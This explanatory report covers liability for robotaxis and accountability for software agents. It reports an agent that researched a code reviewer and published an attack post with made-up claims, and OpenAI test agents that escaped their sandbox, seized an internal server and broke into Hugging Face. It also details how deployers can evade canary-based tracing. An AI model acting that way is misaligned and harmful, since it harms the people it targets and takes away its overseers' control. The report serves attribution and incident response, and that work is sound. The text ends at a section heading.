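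| If a private person has the car | Liable mainly for their own mistakes | Their insurer pays | Their insurer pays, even if they made no mistake |

Having an insurer pay the victim first could weaken the manufacturer's incentive to build a safe car, which is a serious problem if insurers rarely sue to get their money back. But insurers handle many claims, so unlike a single pedestrian, they can notice that one model crashes more than others and charge more to cover it. The British and German approaches seem better for victims with modest injuries, for whom a lawsuit about software makes no financial sense.

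### The new European product rules

Insurers and victims in the European Union will soon find it easier to prove a defect. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, which the 1985 law it replaces left uncertain. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update it released after selling the car, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

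The victim still has to prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
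- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation once the victim shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and it has the data to do so if the car behaved properly. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party was also at fault. If the invented crash happened under these rules and the court found the robotaxi defective, the manufacturer would owe the full loss, as in the last row of the damages table.

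Member states must have national laws in place by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 states will meet the deadline. If a country is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it.

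The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, so most cars already in service will stay under the old ones. An update that substantially changes an older car could bring it under the new rules. Robotaxi companies release updates often, and courts will probably have to decide how large a change counts as substantial.

### When the car only causes a delay

All of these systems work better for a collision than for a blocked ambulance. Doctors can usually connect a broken leg to the impact, but when a patient dies after a delay, the family has to prove that the patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner.

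Suppose 40 out of 100 patients with a certain condition survive if the ambulance comes promptly, and 30 survive if it comes ten minutes late. Sixty would have died anyway, and the delay kills another ten. For any one of the 70 who die, the chance that the delay caused the death is 10 in 70, or about 14 percent. A civil court normally requires a probability of more than 50 percent, so all 70 families would lose their cases, even though the delay killed ten people.

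On these assumptions, a family can win only if the delay more than doubled the risk of death. If 80 of 100 patients survive with prompt care and only 50 with late care, the delay accounts for 30 of the 50 deaths, or 60 percent. A claim would therefore be strongest when a delay of minutes greatly raises the risk of death, as in cardiac arrest or severe bleeding.

Some courts allow a patient to claim for a lost chance of survival, as Massachusetts has in medical malpractice cases since 2008. In the first example, the chance fell from 40 to 30 percent, so a family whose full loss was $2 million could receive about a tenth of it, or $200,000. Courts in California and Texas have rejected this approach in medical cases, as Britain's highest court did in 2005. Even courts that accept it for doctors might not extend it to a company with no relationship to the patient.

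The family must also show how long the car delayed the ambulance. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise replied that the ambulance had a clear path past its car. Video and dispatch records can help settle such disputes, but they cannot show what would have happened to the patient without the delay.

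Requiring someone to pay the victim first might not help either. Britain's rule requires an accident caused by the vehicle, and a court might not regard a patient's worsening condition several streets away as one. Germany's strict liability does not require contact between the car and the victim, but the patient still has to connect the harm to the car's operation. California's SB 1246 avoids the medical question by imposing fines for the obstruction itself, but the patient gets none of that money.

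### Two cases with a human in the seat

The two best-known cases about harm from automated driving both involved a person behind the wheel. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that she was looking at her phone for much of the trip.

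The board also found serious failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and it supervised its safety drivers poorly. Even so, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company criminally. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

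Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no court decided what the company owed. The safety driver's guilty plea also set no precedent about automated driving. The case mainly shows whom prosecutors were willing to charge. If the same crash happened with an empty driver's seat, prosecutors would have to find a criminally careless person inside the company or charge the company itself.

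The *Benavides* case went to a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot helps a driver steer and control speed but requires the driver to supervise it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that McGee bent down for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

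Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, but that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a verdict totaling $243 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

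The jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Florida requires each defendant to pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In October 2025 the judge also penalized Tesla for "willful" violations. The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it.

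The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an insurers' association and two other groups also urge reversal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The appeal appears to be pending.

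Tesla has settled other cases before trial. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* covers one, over a 2023 California crash that killed the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) covers another, over a fatal crash that led to a federal defect investigation.

*Benavides* applies only partly to robotaxis. It shows that a jury can find driving software defective, hold the manufacturer responsible to a bystander and punish it heavily. But the plaintiffs relied on how Tesla had marketed Autopilot and on its failure to keep the driver attentive, and neither argument fits a car that needs no driver. More importantly, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee, the driver. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to bear that share, so it would probably fall on the company unless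 another driver or a pedestrian was at fault.

### Whether blame falls on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the people inside, and in Elish's account the human operator absorbs blame and protects the technology. Vasquez's conviction fits the idea fairly well, though she was employed to watch the road and did not.

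*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. Most chose the crew, even though they had been told that the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For an ordinary journey, 21 chose the crew, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency journey, 19 chose the crew.

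The 18 participants who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average. Only four participants changed their answer between the two journeys, which suggests the group was judging the crew's professional role more than the difficulty of the driving. However, all the participants worked at one station, and fire crews may hold themselves to a stricter standard than the public would. The question was about operational responsibility, not about who should pay.

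Other research on blame is mixed. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people blamed humans less as automation increased. They also cite one by Li and colleagues in which people blamed manufacturers and the government more for a self-driving car's crash than for a human driver's. But they cite other evidence that people hold the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they think the occupants should have foreseen that the car might do harm.

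The court cases suggest that criminal blame and financial liability can fall on different parties. Uber's safety driver was convicted, while Uber was not charged but paid the family. The *Benavides* jury put more blame on the driver than on Tesla but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Victims and their lawyers have a practical reason to pursue the party that can pay, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a person or company is guilty.

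Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will generally protect a person in the driver's seat from criminal liability for how the car drove while an authorized self-driving feature was in control. The person must still keep the car insured and roadworthy, and take over when it properly signals them to.

When nobody is driving, the person most directly involved may be a passenger who opened a door or a remote assistant who approved a maneuver. The assistant could be easy to blame, because a log might show that they clicked the wrong answer seconds before a crash.

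## How to trace a software agent to whoever runs it

A person hit by a robotaxi can usually find the company responsible, because the car has a licence plate, a company name and often a code that connects to a hotline. A software agent may show only an account name or a network address. Neither shows who runs the agent, so the people it harms may not know whom to ask to stop it or to pay for the damage.

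### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for matplotlib, the Python plotting library. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts on the case. After a surge of poor code written with AI, the project had begun to require that every change have a human behind it who could show they understood it.

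The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account "crabby-rathbun" on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents from their own computers with little oversight. The agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labeled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal and considered doing so routine.

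The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him. The post accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity and prejudice, and presented made-up details as fact. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

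Shambaugh then collected the account's public activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He places the code proposal in the same period, which would date it to February 10 at the earliest. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares open-source projects' rules on AI, dates the proposal to February 9.

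Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked. He asked them to prove that the agent was theirs by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

### What the deployer said and what remains unproven

Six days after the attack, the deployer came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had run it with its own accounts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal data. They had also switched between models from several vendors, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

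The deployer had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog frequently, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its post, they told it to "act more professional".

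In a statement, the deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding lines suggest the deployer left out a "not". The deployer did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

The deployer also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the deployer did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

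Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the deployer directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His reasons include that the agent's long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and that their style, including the apostrophes, differed from the deployer's.

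This is good evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence against a deployer who gave the order. A deployer could have typed "write a post attacking him" in a few seconds and left the same 59-hour record. The deployer also had a reason to play down their role and could have invented the personality file. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more skeptical than Shambaugh, concluding that the information online could not show whether the agent had acted autonomously.

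The text sent to and from the agent's models would probably settle whether the deployer ordered what the agent did, because any such order would appear in it. Shambaugh had only the public record on GitHub.

Shambaugh never named the deployer. They had posted their statement on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled it but not who they were. He found clues to their location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. Shambaugh got answers only because the deployer chose to write to him.

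### Why attribution fails

Attribution means connecting an observed action to the agent that took it and to the deployer behind that agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, argue that this is hard mainly because different parties hold the evidence. The table adds a hosting company to their account, though not every agent has one.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
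|---|---|---|
| Affected site | The agent's actions, account name and network address | The model vendor and the deployer |
| Hosting company | The customer's billing details and the machine's traffic | What the customer told the agent to do |
| Model vendor | Text going into and out of the model, and the customer's account | What the agent then did on other sites |
| Deployer | The instructions, settings and full history | Little, but they may not be looking |

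In the matplotlib case, GitHub could see the attack but presumably did not know which vendor's model had written it. The vendor had the text among its customers' sessions but had no reason to look for it. Even in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

Shambaugh wrote that finding the computer behind an OpenClaw agent was "impossible" in practice. That is true for a volunteer, who cannot demand anyone's records, but police and courts can. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs and payments. They worry about volume, because each investigation takes time and involves several organizations, while one deployer can run many agents at once. Manita and Amari cite the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted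 more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet.

Investigators who find the right account may still not know whether the person or the agent acted. Many people let an agent log in with their own password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told the US government that the agent's actions then look exactly like the person's in every log. Its members had seen this at private equity firms, whose AI assistants log in to email and document systems. An employee could be blamed for something the agent did, or could blame the agent for something they did themselves.

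Deployers can make attribution easier by keeping good records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organizations collect and retain evidence after an incident and coordinate with the people affected. But the practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so a hobbyist running one agent as an experiment is unlikely to follow them.

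### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

Chocron and colleagues propose connecting what the victim sees with what the vendor sees by using a canary, a distinctive signal that investigators place in something the agent will read. Most capable agents send what they read to a vendor's model, so the signal should also appear in the vendor's logs, next to the customer's account.

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority that vendors recognize, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
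2. The authority puts a canary where the agent will read it and records when the agent does so.
3. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches every session active in that window and ranks those whose input contained the canary.
5. The vendor reviews the matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can warn the customer, suspend the account, or give the results to the authority for further investigation or legal action.

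The simplest canary is a random code, such as a fake reference number in a message to customer support. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can send it the canary directly. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there. For example, an agent breaking into a company's computers one after another will probably reach the next one on the network, so the authority can leave a marked file there with an alert that goes off when the agent opens it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the vendors find nothing.

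On GitHub, someone could have put a code in a reply to MJ Rathbun's proposal. The deployer's habit of switching vendors would not have prevented a match, because the authority asks all the vendors about the same few minutes and needs only one of them to find the code. Shambaugh's comment rejecting the proposal might have worked in place of a new code, if the vendor still had its logs. Chocron and colleagues note that any long passage the agent read can serve as a canary if it is unique within the time window.

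But other people's agents might have read the same public comment at about the same time, so the vendor would have to check which of the matching sessions later wrote the attack.

The method fails if the agent never reads anything the authority can write to. An agent that publishes an attack and ignores all replies is much harder to trace than one that responds to its victim.

### How well it works

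When deployers were not trying to hide, the search recovered every random code the researchers placed in a conversation or a server's response, as long as the code reached the model. Some codes on web pages never reached it, because agents often strip or summarize a page before sending it to the model. Even when an AI summarized the page first, more than 60 percent of the codes in the eight best positions got through. Codes in visible text and filenames got through more often than codes in hidden parts of a page.

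A deployer who wants to hide can have another program reword everything before the vendor sees it, which destroys a random code. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use traits that survive rewording, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the layout and purpose of a web page. An officer posing as a scam victim might combine traits that are common individually but much rarer together, such as sounding anxious, asking every question twice and repeatedly mentioning a late pension payment.

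The authority secretly picks a few traits at random from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table gives results for five traits. A web page or hacking exercise counted as a match if the vendor's software detected at least four of them, and a conversation counted if it detected at least three.

| What the agent read | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after removal of listed traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
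|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little to hinder tracing, except in conversations. Deployers who knew the full list of traits and rewrote each one wherever it appeared were much better at avoiding being traced. Most of them escaped in conversations, which are short and show each trait in only a few places. A web page's purpose is harder to remove because it is repeated in headings, menus and text.

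Using nine traits instead of five raised recovery in rewritten conversations to 84.7 percent. Rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers. It also cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent in one set of hacking exercises and from 31 to 9 percent in another.

The most determined deployer would drop any session that might contain a canary. Because the deployer does not know which traits the authority picked, the agent has to drop everything with enough traits from the whole list. In the tests, this meant discarding 84 percent of ordinary conversations, 46 percent of web pages and 43 percent of hacking sessions. A scammer who hangs up on most victims will earn much less, but someone who wants to harass only one person might accept the loss.

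The method would probably perform somewhat worse in practice than in these tests. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers generated the conversations with an AI model, built the hacking exercises themselves, and measured false matches in those exercises on only 150 sessions. They did not run the search on a vendor's live logs.

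### False matches and false claims

Even a low false match rate can produce many false matches, because a vendor may have a huge number of sessions active at once. If it had 100,000 in the time window, all conversations, it would wrongly match about 1,500 of them at the 1.5 percent rate in the table.

In a stricter test, which required the software to detect six of nine traits, the researchers found 79 percent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2 percent of the others. That would still match about 200 innocent sessions in the example, far too many for the vendor to suspend on this evidence alone.

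The authority could repeat the test with newly chosen traits. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only 0.2 percent of the 200 innocent sessions would match again, or fewer than one on average. The chance that the right session matches both times would also fall, to about 62 percent. But the errors may not be independent, because a customer with an unusual writing style could match both times. Random codes avoid most of this problem, so it makes sense to try a random code first.

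Someone could also make a false claim to unmask a critic or harass a competitor. Chocron and colleagues therefore want vendors to accept requests only from authenticated authorities with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each can make, and keep records for audit. The vendor should review a match before acting on it. If every platform's abuse team counts as an authority, some will be careless, but if only the police do, a volunteer like Shambaugh may wait a long time for help.

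A correct match identifies only an account. If a criminal opened it with a stolen card or bought access from a reseller, investigators still have to find the person using it.

### Models that run on the deployer's own computer

If the model runs on the deployer's own computer, no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, but their method covers open models that a company hosts for its customers, since that company can search its logs as OpenAI or Anthropic would.

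They argue that the exclusion matters less than it seems because even criminals prefer vendors' models, which are more capable and easier to set up. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies.

This argument is more persuasive for difficult hacking, which needs the best model available, than for harassment. Writing an insulting blog post does not take a frontier model, and Shambaugh points out that open models on personal computers are already widespread and improving. If vendors began tracing agents routinely, more deployers who wanted to hide would probably switch to local models, even if those models were less capable. Investigators would then have to rely on network addresses, payments and the deployer's mistakes.

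### Standing identifiers and registries

Sites could require an agent to carry an identifier from the start, as a car carries a licence plate, instead of tracing it after it causes trouble. A registry would link the identifier to the deployer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity as part of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked how organizations might identify agents on their systems and what information an identifier should include. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who gave the agent permission. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets an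 app use part of someone's account without knowing their password.

In a follow-up post in August, NIST warned against shared passwords because they undermine accountability. The second post in that series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in late October.

NIST's work should help a company identify which of its own agents deleted a file. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun did not belong to matplotlib or to any company that had agreed to follow a standard. The Australian report *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one organization can control all its own agents, and several can agree on common rules, but no central authority can impose rules on the open internet. The report lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to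 fill.

Other groups are building identifiers for use between organizations. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a "Know Your Agent" framework based on open standards. McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (2026) covers work by GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants digital IDs for agents, said federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

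Licence plates work partly because police can stop a car that has none. A website cannot easily block an agent that has no identifier, because the agent can pose as a human. To prevent this, the site would have to make its human users prove that they are human, which is a heavy burden on everyone who wants to report a bug. Without such a check, agent registries will mainly identify deployers who are willing to register.

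A registry of agents would still be worth having. The deployer of MJ Rathbun let it present itself openly as an AI and eventually came forward, so they might have registered it if GitHub had required them to. Many harmful agents probably belong to people who are careless rather than malicious, and responders could use a registry to reach them within minutes.

### Privacy against speed

Constant disclosure is the fastest way to find a deployer. If every agent had displayed its deployer's name and phone number, Shambaugh could have called the deployer within minutes of the attack. Tracing takes longer because someone has to file a report and place a canary, then wait for the agent to read it and for the vendors to search.

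The drawback is that everyone would have to disclose their name because of what a few agents do. A person might send an agent to ask clinics about an abortion or to contact shelters for victims of domestic violence, and every site the agent visited would learn who sent it. Flanagan (2026) raised this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after several groups discussed how to identify agents at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what this would mean for the people they act for.

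On-demand tracing exposes far fewer people. Chocron and colleagues designed it so that deployers do not have to register and the authority never sees unrelated customers' text. It still reduces privacy, because vendors must keep logs of what customers' agents read, and their software must search the sessions of everyone active in the time window.

The best arrangement would probably copy the licence plate more closely. Anyone can read a plate, but the public cannot normally look up the owner's name. An agent could carry a random number, and the registry would reveal the deployer only after a proper legal request. The registry should also forward urgent messages to the deployer immediately, because a victim who wants an agent to stop needs to reach its deployer but does not need to know the deployer's name. Shambaugh made the same distinction when he offered to talk to the deployer anonymously.

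The registry number should change from site to site, or companies could use it to follow one person's agents across the internet. A registry would reduce the number of searches, but investigators would still have to trace agents that aren't registered.

### Open-source projects' rules

Open-source projects already have to decide what to do with contributors who may have no human behind them. Their usual agreements assume a person who can confirm where the code came from, answer questions about it and take legal responsibility. Manita and Amari compared the AI rules of six projects and foundations.

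| Project or foundation | What a human must do | Agents acting alone | Label for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | Understand the change and explain why it is correct | Banned | Required in some cases |
| LLVM (compiler tools) | Review the code and answer questions about it | Banned | Required |
| SymPy (mathematics) | Understand the code | Not addressed | Disclosure required |
| OpenInfra (cloud software) | Understand and check the code | Not banned | Required |
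| Apache | No AI-specific review duty | Not addressed | Recommended |
| Linux Foundation | No AI-specific review duty | Not addressed | None |

The agent MJ Rathbun exposed the difference between these rules within days. matplotlib could reject its code under an existing ban, but SymPy, where the agent also submitted code, had a policy that assumed a human was using the AI and would answer for the result. A contributor pointed out on SymPy's mailing list that "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment on February 13. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue was still open in May. Manita therefore had a stake in the debate, though this does not affect the finding that four of the six policies had no rule for a contributor with no human behind it.

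A ban lets maintainers refuse code without arguing about its quality. It does little against harm like Shambaugh's, which came after he had enforced the rule. matplotlib can also ban the account, but the deployer can open another. It can also report the account to GitHub, which holds the account's records and could use them to contact the deployer or act as the authority in a trace.

LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions would not reliably expose an agent, since an agent can answer questions too. Projects could instead ask first-time contributors for a verified human contact before anyone reviews their code. GitHub could hold the contact details privately, so that volunteers would not have to check IDs and contributors could keep their pseudonyms. Some people would stop contributing, particularly those with good reason not to give any company their name. A project that receives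 few agent submissions may therefore prefer to wait, but one whose volunteers already spend a lot of their free time closing them has a stronger case for asking.

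## How to stop an unattended software agent and limit the damage

Someone harmed by an agent usually needs it to stop before anyone has worked out who runs it. An officer can keep a Waymo from driving by opening its door, but a website that blocks an agent stops only the agent's activity on that site. To stop the agent everywhere, the person harmed has to persuade other companies to cut off the accounts, computer or model it depends on.

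### What the affected party can do alone

An affected party who cannot reach the deployer should take four steps:

1. Record the agent's messages, account names and network addresses, the exact times, and copies of anything it changed.
2. Block the agent's accounts and connections on the affected systems.
3. Revoke every credential the agent holds there. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission.
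4. Contact the platform, the hosting company, the model vendor and the police, and ask each to preserve its records.

If the agent is deleting files or moving money, responders should block it first. They can often do this without losing the evidence. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had taken over an internal software server. The company took the server offline but kept its storage for investigators.

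Blocking a network address may do little to stop an agent, because the agent can switch to another. The agents that broke into Hugging Face passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Revoking a credential works whatever address the agent uses, but the affected party has to know which credentials the agent has. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic, so replacing every secret the agent could have read is safer. Changing a password may leave existing logins open, and those need to be closed separately.

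Working out what an agent did can be a large job. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

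Hugging Face advises other organizations to have such a model ready before an incident. This is good advice for a company with suitable hardware, but a volunteer project would probably need outside help.

### Who else can stop it

The table compares the parties that can intervene. The times are rough estimates because complaints about agents have no equivalent of California's 30-second rule for robotaxi companies.

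| Party | What it can stop | How fast | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Actions on its own systems | Minutes after someone notices | What the agent is doing elsewhere |
| Platform | The agent's account and posts | Minutes once it decides, but reviewing a complaint may take days | The deployer's accounts on other services |
| Hosting company | The machine running the agent | Minutes once it accepts the complaint | What the agent was supposed to be doing |
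| Model vendor | The customer's access to the model | Minutes for a known account, longer if it must find the account | What the agent did on other sites |
| Police | Little directly, but they can seek records and court orders | Days or longer | Anything the companies have not disclosed |
| Deployer | The whole agent | Minutes if someone is paying attention | Harm that nobody has reported |

The platform to contact is the one where the harm is happening. The matplotlib project, for example, could not itself take down MJ Rathbun's blog post.

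The vendor can act quickly only if it knows which customer to cut off. Otherwise, someone first has to trace the agent. Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new actions, but any program it has already installed on another computer may keep running. The agent may also be able to switch to another vendor's model, as MJ Rathbun's deployer had arranged.

A complaint to a hosting company can lead to another victim of the agent instead of its operator. In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked from a program that a customer of the hosting company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Modal could have shut the program down, but this would not have stopped the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

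That machine also held valuable evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most affected parties should ask the hosting company for such logs, because entering someone else's computer may be illegal even for a victim.

Each complaint should include the times and account names, and ask for something specific, such as suspending an account. It should also ask the company to forward an urgent message to its customer. The customer may be the deployer, who can stop the agent everywhere and may not know that anything is wrong.

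### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' records, and the evaluation group METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

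The timeline combines the companies' accounts with METR's. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. On-call staff trace this to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server. It resumes hacking tests on July 7 |
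| July 8 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system |
| July 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs end |
| July 13, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action in the intrusion, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
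| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | The companies connect their findings |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the break-in. On Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. Both could be true if the first warnings came on Saturday and staff recognized their importance later. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them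 or gave them high enough priority.

Hugging Face seems to have ended the intrusion by cutting network access, but the attack was already slowing. Daily counts from noze work out to about 320 actions an hour on July 11, 162 on July 12 and 79 on July 13. Wijk and colleagues also describe the attack as winding down after many runs ended on July 12, though they could not establish why. Hugging Face might therefore have taken longer to stop the attack if all the agents had kept running.

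Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not fix the problem at OpenAI. On July 19, agents powered by a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server. An organization that stops one agent therefore also has to remove anything the agent left behind that another could use.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17, but apparently neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection three days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Hugging Face might have been able to contact OpenAI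 sooner, depending on when its staff first noticed the server name.

### Why OpenAI did not stop the agents sooner

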